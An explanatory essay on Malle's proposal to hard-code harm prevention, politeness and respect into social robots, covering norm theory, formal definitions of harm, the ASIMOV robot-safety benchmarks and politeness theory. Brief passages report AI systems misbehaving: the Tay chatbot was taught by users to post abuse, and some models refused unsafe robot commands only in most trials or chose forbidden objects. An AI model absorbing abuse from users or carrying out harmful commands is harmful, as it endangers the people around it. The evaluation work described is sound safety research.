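# Harm Prevention, Politeness and Respect as Basic Norms for Social Robots

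## The proposal to build three norms into social robots

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) defines a social robot as one that works with people, looks after them or helps them. This includes a nurse's assistant that carries medication to patients and a helper in a senior home. Such robots take part in everyday interactions, where people have many expectations of each other, such as speaking quietly in a patient's room, announcing themselves before entering and waiting their turn. Researchers in robot ethics ask which of these expectations a robot should meet and how engineers could make it meet them.

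Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, proposed that a social robot should have three basic norms before it learns any others: to prevent harm, be polite and show respect. He made the proposal in *How to Raise a Moral Robot*, an opinion piece that the science news site Live Science published on 2 April 2015. He was then about a year into a project on the subject, which the US Office of Naval Research funded at Brown, Tufts University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In an interview about the project in *Can a machine have morals?* (Stacey, 2014), Malle said that keeping robots amoral "would simply be unethical" if they interact with people and make more and more decisions.

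### A robot that learns from everyone

The essay starts from the film *Chappie*, whose title character is a robot that begins helpless and ignorant and learns fast from the people around it, including a group of criminals. Malle criticized much of the plot but thought this part was right. A month later, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he argued that a robot living with people has to learn because human behavior varies too much for anyone to program the right responses in advance. But a robot allowed to learn anything, in any surroundings, could become one of the "brutal bullies" in the *Chappie* essay as easily as a sage.

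The problem has since become more practical, because language models that can learn arbitrary norms could presumably learn vicious ones too. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes models that pick up a community's norms by watching which behaviors its members sanction, even norms unrelated to anything in the training data. *NormGym* (2026) tests the same skill with 50 arbitrary norms, and gives a newcomer 200 steps to infer the one in force.

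Malle described two ways to limit what a robot learns. In "reactionary" robot learning, programmers write rules that prohibit the robot from learning anything socially undesirable. In "democratic" robot learning, which he called more moderate, programmers hard-code a small number of fundamental norms, and the robot learns the rest from the community that raises it. He gave no extended case against the reactionary design, but it would require programmers to foresee everything undesirable that a robot could pick up, in every setting, and that list may be about as long as the list of human norms. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, held that programming the whole network of norms in advance is impossible.

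Malle wrote that the fundamental norms will have to include prevention of harm (especially to humans), politeness and respect, but he did not give a complete list. Programmers install these three norms without a community vote, so the label "democratic" can mislead. The robot learns specific norms, which define what politeness means in a given context and when one fundamental norm gives way to another, as when someone drops politeness to save a person from harm. The community settles disputes between teachers. If one person teaches the robot to share and another teaches it to steal, the robot should ask the community at large which teacher is legitimate, because at least a majority typically holds a community's norms.

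Later work has the same two layers of general and specific norms. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) describes Rosie, a childcare robot that starts with generic norms, queries a language model about whether a child's request would violate any of them, and stores the specific answer for next time. Rosie therefore learns from a model trained on childcare scenarios, whereas Malle wanted robots to learn from a community. *NormAct* (2026), a test for the planners that choose a robot's actions, gives the planner either no hint, a broad category of norm or the exact rule for the scene. Comparing the results can show whether a planner that has the general norm can also identify what it requires in a particular scene.

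Malle saw a weakness in having robots learn norms from a community. People are mostly kind to their own group but can be ruthless toward outsiders, and a robot might learn that ruthlessness too. A majority check would not prevent this if the majority shared the hostility. Malle wrote that society would have to protect robots from learning such hostility, but he did not say how. In his design, that protection would come largely from the fundamental norms, which could provide it only if they also covered people outside the robot's community.

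### What counts as a norm

The essay uses the word "norm" without defining it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) defined a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction (the norm's prevalence) and demand that each other follow it (its normative demand). "Enough" typically means a majority, according to Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, though the threshold may vary with the type of norm and the community.

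The demand condition separates norms from preferences and habits. Malle, Bello and Scheutz use coffee as an example. Many people take milk in their coffee, but this is only a common preference because nobody insists that others do the same. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. A robot at an ice-cream stand on a hot day would see many people standing in line and many eating ice cream, and it could not tell just by counting them that only standing in line is an obligation. Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms. They govern a large class of actions across many contexts, while a norm prescribes what to do in a particular context.

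By that test, the three fundamental norms look rather like values. "Be respectful" names no particular action or context. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) count "showing respect" as a norm, at the abstract end of a range that also includes rules about when to hold out one's hand for a handshake. But when researchers ask people for norms, the answers are mostly specific. The group showed 80 online participants pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. Across eight settings, 70 of the 80 most common prescriptions appeared in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. The result fits Malle's plan to leave specific norms to learning. It is weak evidence on whether people also hold the three abstract norms, since people shown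 a picture of a library are likely to give concrete answers.

The definition deliberately leaves out sanctions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz expected violations to bring criticism or worse, but they could conceive of a norm that a community upholds without any sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead defines a behavior as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The difference matters particularly for politeness, because on the sanction-based view a courtesy that nobody enforces, even with a frown, is not a norm.

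Norms come in three types. A prescription tells an agent to do something, a prohibition tells it not to, and a permission leaves it free. In a robot's planning, prescriptions would set goals, prohibitions would stop the pursuit of a goal when some step or result falls under the ban, and permissions would let existing goals stand. The 2019 paper writes a norm as

N = D(A, C)

where D gives the action A in the context C a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means optional and 1 means prescribed, and the values in between express how strong the demand is. Prevalence can enter as a confidence interval around the value. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) put a similar interval into Pepper, a humanoid robot, which asks its human partner what it may do in a new setting and adjusts the interval with each answer.

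The 2020 chapter changes the scale to run from −1 to +1, with permissions at 0, so a value d on the old scale becomes 2d − 1. It also makes a more substantive change by adding the community as a term in the formula, since the same action in the same kind of room can have different values for different communities. A robot's rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the community it applies to.

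People seem to distinguish between stronger and weaker norms. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) reports four studies in which English speakers ranked or rated words by the strength of the norm they express. In the last study, participants imagined being taught the norms of a community they were joining, and judged from the teacher's wording how strongly the community wanted a behavior or tried to deter it. The analysis included 190 people, split between prescriptions and prohibitions. Their ratings clearly separated five terms of each type on a scale from 1 to 11.

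| Prescription | Mean strength | Prohibition | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

In introducing these studies, Malle remarked that paying for one's order in a coffee shop is more strongly prescribed than being polite. He offered this as an intuition and did not measure it, but it is hard to dispute. It implies that politeness must be a fundamental norm in his proposal for some reason other than how strongly it is prescribed.

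Being a norm is also not enough to justify including any of the three. The definition doesn't require a norm to be good. If most members of a community insult outsiders and expect each other to, then insulting outsiders is a norm there. Now suppose a robot with a built-in rule of respect arrives in a workplace where people neither show respect nor expect it. However admirable the rule is, it is not a norm there, so the robot's programmers cannot defend it by appeal to local norms. A fundamental norm therefore needs a justification beyond being common, especially where hard-coding it would make a difference. Malle's broader framework is an attempt to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another. It was not meant to provide such a justification and, as Malle wrote, does not determine what "true" moral competence is.

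### The argument in steps

Malle did not set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from the essay, the Robohub article and his work with Scheutz, it runs roughly like this:

1. Human behavior is too varied, and the network of human norms too large, for programmers to equip a social robot fully in advance.
2. A social robot must therefore learn most of its norms from people.
3. Some of those people will teach it badly, and a robot without limits on its learning may take up what they teach.
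4. Programmers must therefore fix something before the learning starts.
5. They should fix only a little, because a long list of rules and bans would bring back the difficulty in premise 1.
6. Preventing harm is one of the primary functions of morality, and social interactions could not succeed without politeness and respect.
7. Programmers should therefore hard-code harm prevention, politeness and respect, and let the robot learn from its community what each of them requires.

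Premise 5 is a reconstruction, because Malle asks for "a small number" of norms without saying why the number should be small. A real case supports premise 3: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Malle and colleagues cite Tay alongside Chappie but draw a less alarming conclusion. They point out that children have bad teachers too, and that we must trust communities to make up for them. The more that trust is justified, the less need there is for step 4.

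The move from premise 6 to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Even if interaction fails without politeness, it does not follow that programmers must supply it. If Malle is right, any community whose interactions succeed already practices politeness, and so could teach it to the robot. Hard-coding would matter mainly when the robot's teachers are unrepresentative, or before it has met enough of them. The case for hard-coding harm prevention is stronger. As the 2019 paper notes, an agent that learns from disapproval learns a prohibition only when it commits or sees a violation. That violation may injure a patient, which is worse than the awkward moment that impoliteness may cause.

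### Three meanings of "constraint"

In the Robohub article, Malle wrote that a robot could abide by norms by integrating them "as constraints into its own action planning". "Constraint" can mean three things, and the proposal changes with each meaning. One case that illustrates the difference is a robot that has a norm against lying but could save someone's life by telling a lie.

A constraint may be a limit that the agent never crosses, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, gives the example of a sheriff who may not violate one innocent person's rights even to save as many innocent lives as possible. A robot that treats the norm against lying as a side constraint tells the truth even when someone dies as a result.

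A constraint may also be a heavily weighted penalty. Malle and colleagues use this approach to build norms into planning in the 2020 chapter, where the robot looks for the action that achieves its goal with the lowest total penalty for violating norms. It would tell the lie, since a strong prescription to save a life outweighs a moderate prohibition on lying. The robot receives penalties for violations but no rewards for compliance, because it obeys countless prohibitions at every moment (such as not crashing into the objects around it) and would collect rewards without end. The chapter also allows for a hard threshold, such as a demand value of 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm against another. Read literally, this rule requires the robot to consult a human about every trade-off involving a prohibition, since prohibitions have negative values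 on the chapter's scale.

Finally, a constraint may limit what the robot can learn but not how it acts. The robot might well tell the lie under such a constraint, but no teacher could train it to stop counting lies as violations.

In the 2015 essay, hard-coding a norm limits what the robot can learn. The robot may still break at least one hard-coded norm, since Malle lets it drop politeness to save someone from harm. He did not say whether it may ever set harm prevention aside. Hard-coding also gives weaker protection than the term suggests, because the robot learns from its community how to apply the norms and when to make exceptions. A gang that could not delete the norm of respect could still teach the robot that respecting the gang requires beating an informer.

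Malle's later papers loosen the constraint further. In the 2019 paper, robots start with legal, moral and social norms and then update them. In the 2020 chapter, researchers collect a "Starting Norm Base" from the community before the robot starts work. Human teachers can then add norms and correct the strength of existing ones. Neither paper sets aside any norms that teaching cannot change.

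## What a norm against harm requires of a robot

Malle did not define harm prevention, and the phrase covers three duties. A robot may have to avoid causing harm, to step in when harm would otherwise happen, or to stop other people from causing it. Under the first duty, a robot that carries medication around a hospital ward must not run into anyone or hand out the wrong pills. The second requires it to act when it passes a choking patient. The third requires it to intervene when a visitor offers peanuts to a patient with a nut allergy.

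Malle's examples involve more than one of these duties. In the Robohub article, he called product safety features the simplest form of machine morality, and gave the example of a hot iron that shuts off after a certain time. This feature prevents only harm that the iron itself would cause. But the article opens with harder cases, including a self-driving car whose drunk owner wants to take over the driving because her child urgently needs a hospital. To prevent a crash, the car would have to stop her from driving, which might delay the child's treatment.

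### Asimov's First Law

The best-known rule against robots harming people comes from Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942). Under his First Law, a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. A robot can usually obey the first half by standing still, but the second half requires it to act when someone is in danger.

The first half of the law prohibits causing harm, but the inaction clause prescribes action, and it would constantly give the robot new goals because someone nearby is nearly always at some risk. A medication robot that followed the clause literally would abandon its round to look for wet floors and loose rugs. The clause also covers harm that people cause, so the robot has a duty to stop them. To do so, it has to predict what someone is about to do and judge whether it is dangerous. It may even have to block or grab the person, which could violate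 the ban on causing harm.

The clause would also make a robot easy to divert, since a patient who wanted its attention could walk into danger on purpose. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the plot of *Runaround*, in which a robot circles a pool of fuel because its order to fetch the fuel and its rule to protect itself balance out. A man ends this by deliberately putting himself in danger, because saving him outranks everything else.

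A workable norm would probably tie the duty to step in to the robot's job. Malle expected near-future robots to have specific roles in limited settings. A robot that walks patients to the bathroom could then have a duty to keep them from falling but no duty to patrol the hospital. However, this makes it harder to separate causing harm from letting it happen. If the robot's job is to hold a patient's arm and it lets go, most people would say that it caused the fall, though whether they would be right depends on what harm is.

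### Worse off than what?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. A rival account lists bad conditions, such as pain, disease and disability, and defines harm as causing one of them. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, even though being left with the other half is not a bad condition.

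The comparative account has two well-known problems. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates the first with an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simplest reading of the account, Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. A robot that applied this reading would count it as harm whenever it did not bring a patient an extra pillow.

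Both papers solve this by comparing what happened with a default that depends on the situation. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, he can expect them this year too, so Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a country where waiters do not expect them.

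The second problem is preemption, where one cause produces a harm just before another would have. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. By the same reasoning, a robot that knocks a patient over does no harm if a runaway trolley was about to knock the patient over anyway. Bradley called the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with more coherent concepts. Philosophers may be able to do without the concept of harm, but programmers who want to build a norm against harm into a robot need some version of it.

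### Two formal definitions

Both groups use causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, so that a user can change an action in the model and calculate what would have happened instead. For simple cases, Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome that followed. The sum runs over every outcome y* that a default action could have led to, and P is the probability of that outcome for this person, given what actually happened to her. U measures how well off an outcome leaves her. The "max" term excludes any y* that would have been no better for her than y. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

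Suppose that half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so someone comparing only survival rates would have no preference between them. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1 with no treatment as the default, while the first treatment's is zero. Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer the first.

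They also prove that an action's expected utility minus that of the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that only maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make the agent more cautious, programmers can subtract λ × h from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. They tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

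Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. Her outcome is worse than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A technical sense of "caused" solves the preemption problem. When modelers test whether an action was a cause, they may keep other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If modelers keep the fact that the cannonball did not kill him but remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

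A third condition, for "strict" harm, is that the alternative would not have left the person worse off. In the paper's example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the only options were to steer or do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. The verdict therefore depends on which options the modeler includes, and a manufacturer could make its robot look less harmful by leaving some out.

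The two definitions give different answers in some cases. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues say the doctor clearly harmed the patient. They object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if the default action is to follow the guidelines, since the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues answer that the question of whether the doctor harmed the patient implies a different default, namely no treatment.

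They also give their own counterexample, in which a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch the river. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If a modeler holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed him. But nothing the officer could have done would have helped. This seems a serious objection for robotics, since a robot will often be near an accident that it could not have prevented.

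Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by letting the user choose which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives modelers too much freedom to get the result they want. Two cases support leaving the choice to the user. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which keeps a better thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The causal structure is the same, yet many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. If they are right, no formula based only on causal structure and utilities can handle both cases, and the user has to decide which effects matter.

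Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it, and Richens and colleagues leave it to the user. This creates a difficulty for Malle's proposal, in which harm prevention was supposed to be in place before the robot learned its community's norms. The robot can't tell a harm from a missed benefit until it knows what people in that community can expect of each other. Programmers can avoid this difficulty for broken bones, since nearly everyone expects not to have any, but not for tips and courtesies, where expectations vary more.

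### A robot that steadies patients

In an invented example, 10% of the patients on a ward fall when they get out of bed without help. If a care robot steadies them, only 2% fall, but its grip bruises another 5%. If a fall counts as a loss of 1 and a bruise as a loss of 0.1, the total loss among 1,000 patients is 100 without the robot and 25 with it (20 from falls and 5 from bruises). Steadying patients is clearly better overall, but it harms 50 people who would have been unharmed if the robot had left them alone.

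The 2% who still fall could be people whom the robot failed to save, or people whom it pulled off balance. The rates are the same in both cases:

| Patients per 1,000 | If steadying causes no falls | If steadying causes all remaining falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with or without the robot | 20 | 0 |
| Saved from a fall | 80 | 100 |
| Fall only because of the robot | 0 | 20 |
| Bruised, would not have fallen | 50 | 50 |
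| Unhurt either way | 850 | 830 |
| Total benefit | 80 | 100 |
| Total harm | 5 | 25 |

The net gain is 75 in both columns, but the robot does five times as much harm in the second. A hospital could not tell the two cases apart by counting falls, even in a large randomized trial, because nobody can observe the same patient getting up both with and without help. The hospital would need to know how the falls happened, for example from video of the robot's grip.

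A harm-averse robot using the formula of Richens and colleagues subtracts λ times the harm from an action's utility. If standing by is the default and steadying causes no falls, the robot steadies patients only if λ is below 15. Richens and colleagues tried values of 10 and 100 in their drug example. At 100, this robot would let 80 people fall to avoid bruising 50. If steadying causes all the remaining falls, the limit drops to 3, and the robot would stand by even at 10.

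Now suppose the hospital bought the robot to steady patients, so steadying is the default. Standing by then causes a harm of 80, and the robot will steady patients however harm-averse it is. But steadying causes no harm relative to this default, so the bruises aren't counted, as in the allergic-reaction case. A hospital would do better to use this default to decide what the robot does and the earlier one to identify whom it has hurt.

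With full health as the default level, Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the 50 bruised patients as harmed. The case is harder when the robot bruises a patient while saving them from a fall. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. They find harm only if the rescuer could have pulled her out without breaking it and if the default is an unbroken arm rather than survival. Whether the robot harmed the patient would likewise depend on whether it could have used a gentler grip.

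The example also shows that the First Law can contradict itself. The robot can't know in advance whom it will bruise by steadying them, so the rule against harming anyone forbids it to steady anyone, while the rule against letting anyone come to harm requires it to do so. Engineers who want such a robot to be useful must let it risk small harms to prevent larger ones, at least for patients who agree to its help.

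### Insults and other harms without injury

On the counterfactual comparative account, anything that leaves a person worse off can count as harm, including fear, shame and a damaged reputation. Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that a robot's behavior might make people feel "unsafe, disrespected, rejected, or humiliated". They note that research on robots that handle objects rarely looks at psychological safety, and that most work on safe collaboration is about avoiding injury. Research on how robots move through a room has gone further, with rules such as keeping out of people's personal space and passing on the right.

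The position paper's main proposal is that robots should learn what to avoid, because people find it easier to say what is antisocial than what is perfectly sociable. The paper does not measure how much psychological harm robots do. If a robot's movement bothers a person, she could push its arm away, and the robot would learn to keep within limits that she finds comfortable. These limits would differ from person to person. Like harm prevention, this approach consists of prohibitions, but they cover much of what most people would call manners.

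If a robot calls a patient stupid and she is upset for the rest of the day, the robot has harmed her, because she is worse off than if it had said nothing. If other patients think less of her afterwards, that may be a further harm, and it could happen even if she never heard the remark. But if she laughs it off and nobody else hears it, she is no worse off. The remark was still rude, but whether rudeness is wrong when it hurts nobody is a separate question.

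So only part of politeness falls under harm prevention. Local etiquette also helps determine what counts as harm. A robot that passes someone in a corridor without greeting her seems only to have failed to benefit her. But if everyone in the building greets everyone else, she can expect a greeting as an American waiter can expect a tip, and omitting it may count as a small harm.

Some developers already treat conduct toward people as a matter of safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of robot models from Google DeepMind, lists respectful dialogue among its layers of safety, alongside collision avoidance. Programmers who follow this approach will have to weight injuries far more heavily than insults. Otherwise a robot might hesitate to shout at someone about to step in front of a vehicle.

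### Physical safety standards

Manufacturers limit physical harm mainly by following technical standards. The one that most closely fits Malle's social robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for personal care robots and was revising by 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites two standards for factories. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers a broad range of physical hazards from industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066:2016 gives early guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people.

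The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged humanoid robot may then fall on someone. In 2025, ISO was still drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Because it is for industrial robots, it would not settle what a humanoid may do in a senior home.

Limits on force and speed mostly serve the duty not to cause harm, and they work regardless of what the robot understands. But they can't cover everything a robot might do with ordinary objects. For example, a robot that hands a toddler a cup of hot coffee could cause a burn even if it moves slowly and gently and stays within its force limits.

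### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the missing part semantic safety. It covers the common-sense constraints of everyday places, which are too numerous to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether the AI models that control robots understand such constraints. Its scenarios come from hospital injury reports and from photographs of homes and offices that the researchers edited with an image generator to add dangers. In a typical question, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the trash, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable.

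The score measures how often a model's judgments match those of humans. The best result was 84.3%, from a model whose prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules that the researchers had generated from the same kinds of data. It did better than models with no constitution and models with rules written by people. However, the researchers acknowledge that "undesirable" is broader than "harmful". It covers preferences as well as injuries and varies from person to person, so the 84.3% does not show how often a model correctly identifies harm.

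Jindal and colleagues addressed part of this in ASIMOV-2.0, which includes questions specifically about injuries. In one scenario, based on a real case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury and its severity, then say how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk. Other questions use short AI-generated videos of accidents, or AI-generated images of objects with a description of the robot's physical limits.

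Models available in September 2025 did worse as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury from a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The top score on questions about the effect of an action was 74%. Every family of models was worse at recognizing risks in video than in text, and GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 40%. When models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits, they chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller and faster models, which are more practical to run on the robot itself, generally did worse, although more time to reason helped all of them.

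ASIMOV-2.0 tests the duty to prevent harm as well as the duty not to cause it. For each video, the model has to give the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which lets researchers measure Asimov's inaction clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. An error of that size is worse if it is late, because the robot can then no longer prevent the injury, whereas intervening early may only be a nuisance.

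The benchmark still leaves out much of what the definitions of harm require. It makes a kind of counterfactual comparison, between the severity of the most likely injury before and after an action. But the most likely result of steadying a patient is no injury, so the 5% whom the robot bruises would not affect the answer. The injury types come from emergency-room records, so the benchmark also leaves out humiliation. And a model can answer every question correctly without its robot acting on the answers.

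Later tests come closer to measuring what robots do. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark measures whether the model that plans a robot's steps refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. They also report that it followed safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. The 2025 figures therefore probably understate what current models can do, though the newer results are a developer's claims about its own product.

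*Inspect Robots* (2026) provides a small outside check. It tested six recent models on four unsafe instructions for a robot. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Refusing only most of the time is a weak safety record, although damaging a doll makes no person worse off, and the models may have taken that into account.

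Refusal is also only part of handling risk. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for focusing on narrow aspects of safety, such as whether a model accepts or refuses an instruction. It also tests the choice between letting a robot recover on its own and having a human take over. This test is more relevant to the duty not to let harm happen, since a robot that refuses to move while a patient falls has failed in that duty. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates a model under test conditions. That evaluation does not certify the whole robot or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

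Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its tests are enough for a hospital. The model card for its planning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A robot that steadied patients or brought them their medication would probably fall under that ban.

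## What politeness is and how a robot could follow it

A robot can keep a patient free of harm and still be rude to her, for instance by talking over her when she answers a question. Politeness is the norm against such conduct, but researchers disagree about what it is. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, found that linguists had described it as formality, deference, indirectness, etiquette and tact, among other things. Many define it as socially appropriate behavior. That definition works in any culture but is too vague to be much use in research. It wouldn't help a programmer either, because telling a robot to behave appropriately doesn't specify what it should do.

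More specifically, politeness is conduct that follows shared conventions for showing consideration to others. People can follow the conventions without being considerate, and vice versa, so a robot needs some grasp of both the conventions and consideration.

### Etiquette and manners

The advice columnist Judith Martin, who writes as Miss Manners, distinguishes etiquette from manners. Etiquette is the set of particular rules that a culture follows, and manners are the principles that give those rules their authority. In *Rude Inquiry*, MacLachlan (2021) reports that the philosopher Karen Stohr adopts this distinction, and illustrates it with the example of a guest arriving at someone's home. In some countries the guest should take off her shoes, and in others she should keep them on. In both cases, a polite guest follows the rule to show respect and appreciation for her host's hospitality.

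The Emily Post Institute's *The Principles of Etiquette* makes much the same distinction but uses the words differently. It calls the particular acts, such as holding doors and saying "please", "manners", and treats the principles behind them as part of etiquette.

In a 2004 column in The Spokesman-Review, Martin complained about people who adopted the more expensive rituals of etiquette but saw no moral point in them. They took pride in mastering the forms while violating what she called the basic principle of manners, consideration of others. A robot that had only memorized rules would have a similar problem. A wheeled robot has no shoes, so a rule about taking them off wouldn't apply to it. If it also had the principle, it might work out that it should wipe its wheels or stay off the carpet.

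Besides the principle, a robot has to learn local customs from local people or from data about them. Nobody could deduce from "appreciate your host's hospitality" that guests take their shoes off in one country and keep them on in another. This fits Malle's split between built-in and learned norms fairly well.

Sometimes the principle requires breaking the rule. In a story that is probably untrue, the Shah of Persia drank from his finger bowl at dinner with Queen Victoria, and she drank from hers to spare him embarrassment. A robot that knew only the rule might have embarrassed him by explaining what the bowl was for.

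### Face and the acts that threaten it

The most influential theory of politeness comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They observed that speakers of different languages build polite remarks in strikingly similar ways, and they attributed this to a concern for face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public image a person claims for herself. They divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to act without interference.

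Many ordinary remarks threaten a person's positive or negative face, and Brown and Levinson called them face-threatening acts. A robot that tells a patient he has buttoned his shirt wrongly threatens his positive face, because the remark implies criticism. A robot that asks him to move his chair threatens his negative face, because he would have to do something he had not planned.

A speaker can choose among five strategies. The University of Southampton's teaching exercise *social interaction and face* illustrates them with someone who is waiting for a bus and discovers she has no money. The table lists her options beside those of a hospital robot that needs someone to clear a corridor, with both sets ordered from bluntest to most cautious.

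| Strategy | Getting money for the bus | Getting someone to clear a corridor | Weight of the act (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | "Give me some money!" | "Move." | 3–4 |
| Positive politeness | Ask as a pal | "Let's make room for the linen, Ana." | 5–7 |
| Negative politeness | Apologize for the trouble, then ask | "Excuse me, could I get past?" | 8–10 |
| Hint | Remark that one is out of cash | "This corridor is rather narrow." | 11–13 |
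| No request | Walk home | Wait, or take another route | 14–15 |

Positive politeness appeals to closeness, while negative politeness acknowledges the other person's right to be left alone. Brown and Levinson ranked negative politeness as safer, because a speaker who makes a friendly request may assume more closeness than the hearer feels. A hint is safer still because, according to the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), someone who drops a hint cannot be held to any particular intention.

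The right strategy depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson calculated this as a sum:

W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the act, D the social distance between speaker and hearer, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R the size of the imposition. The greater the weight, the more cautious the strategy should be. They ranked the strategies but did not specify the weights at which a speaker should move from one to the next, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

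### A robot in a corridor

Suppose the robot is pushing a cart of linen and finds someone in its way. It scores social distance, power and imposition from 1 to 5 each and adds the scores, so the weight of a request ranges from 3 to 15.

The first person is a visitor the robot has never met, so distance is 5. Power is 2, because the visitor cannot give the robot orders but could complain about it. Imposition is 1, because he only has to step aside. The total is 8, and the robot says, "Excuse me, could I get past?"

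The next person is Ana, a nurse who works with the robot every day. Distance is 1, power is 4 because she can tell the robot what to do, and the imposition is again 1. The total is 6, so the robot can use the friendlier request. But if Ana is counting out pills on a trolley that she would have to move, the imposition rises to 3 and the total to 8. The robot should then ask her as carefully as it asked the visitor.

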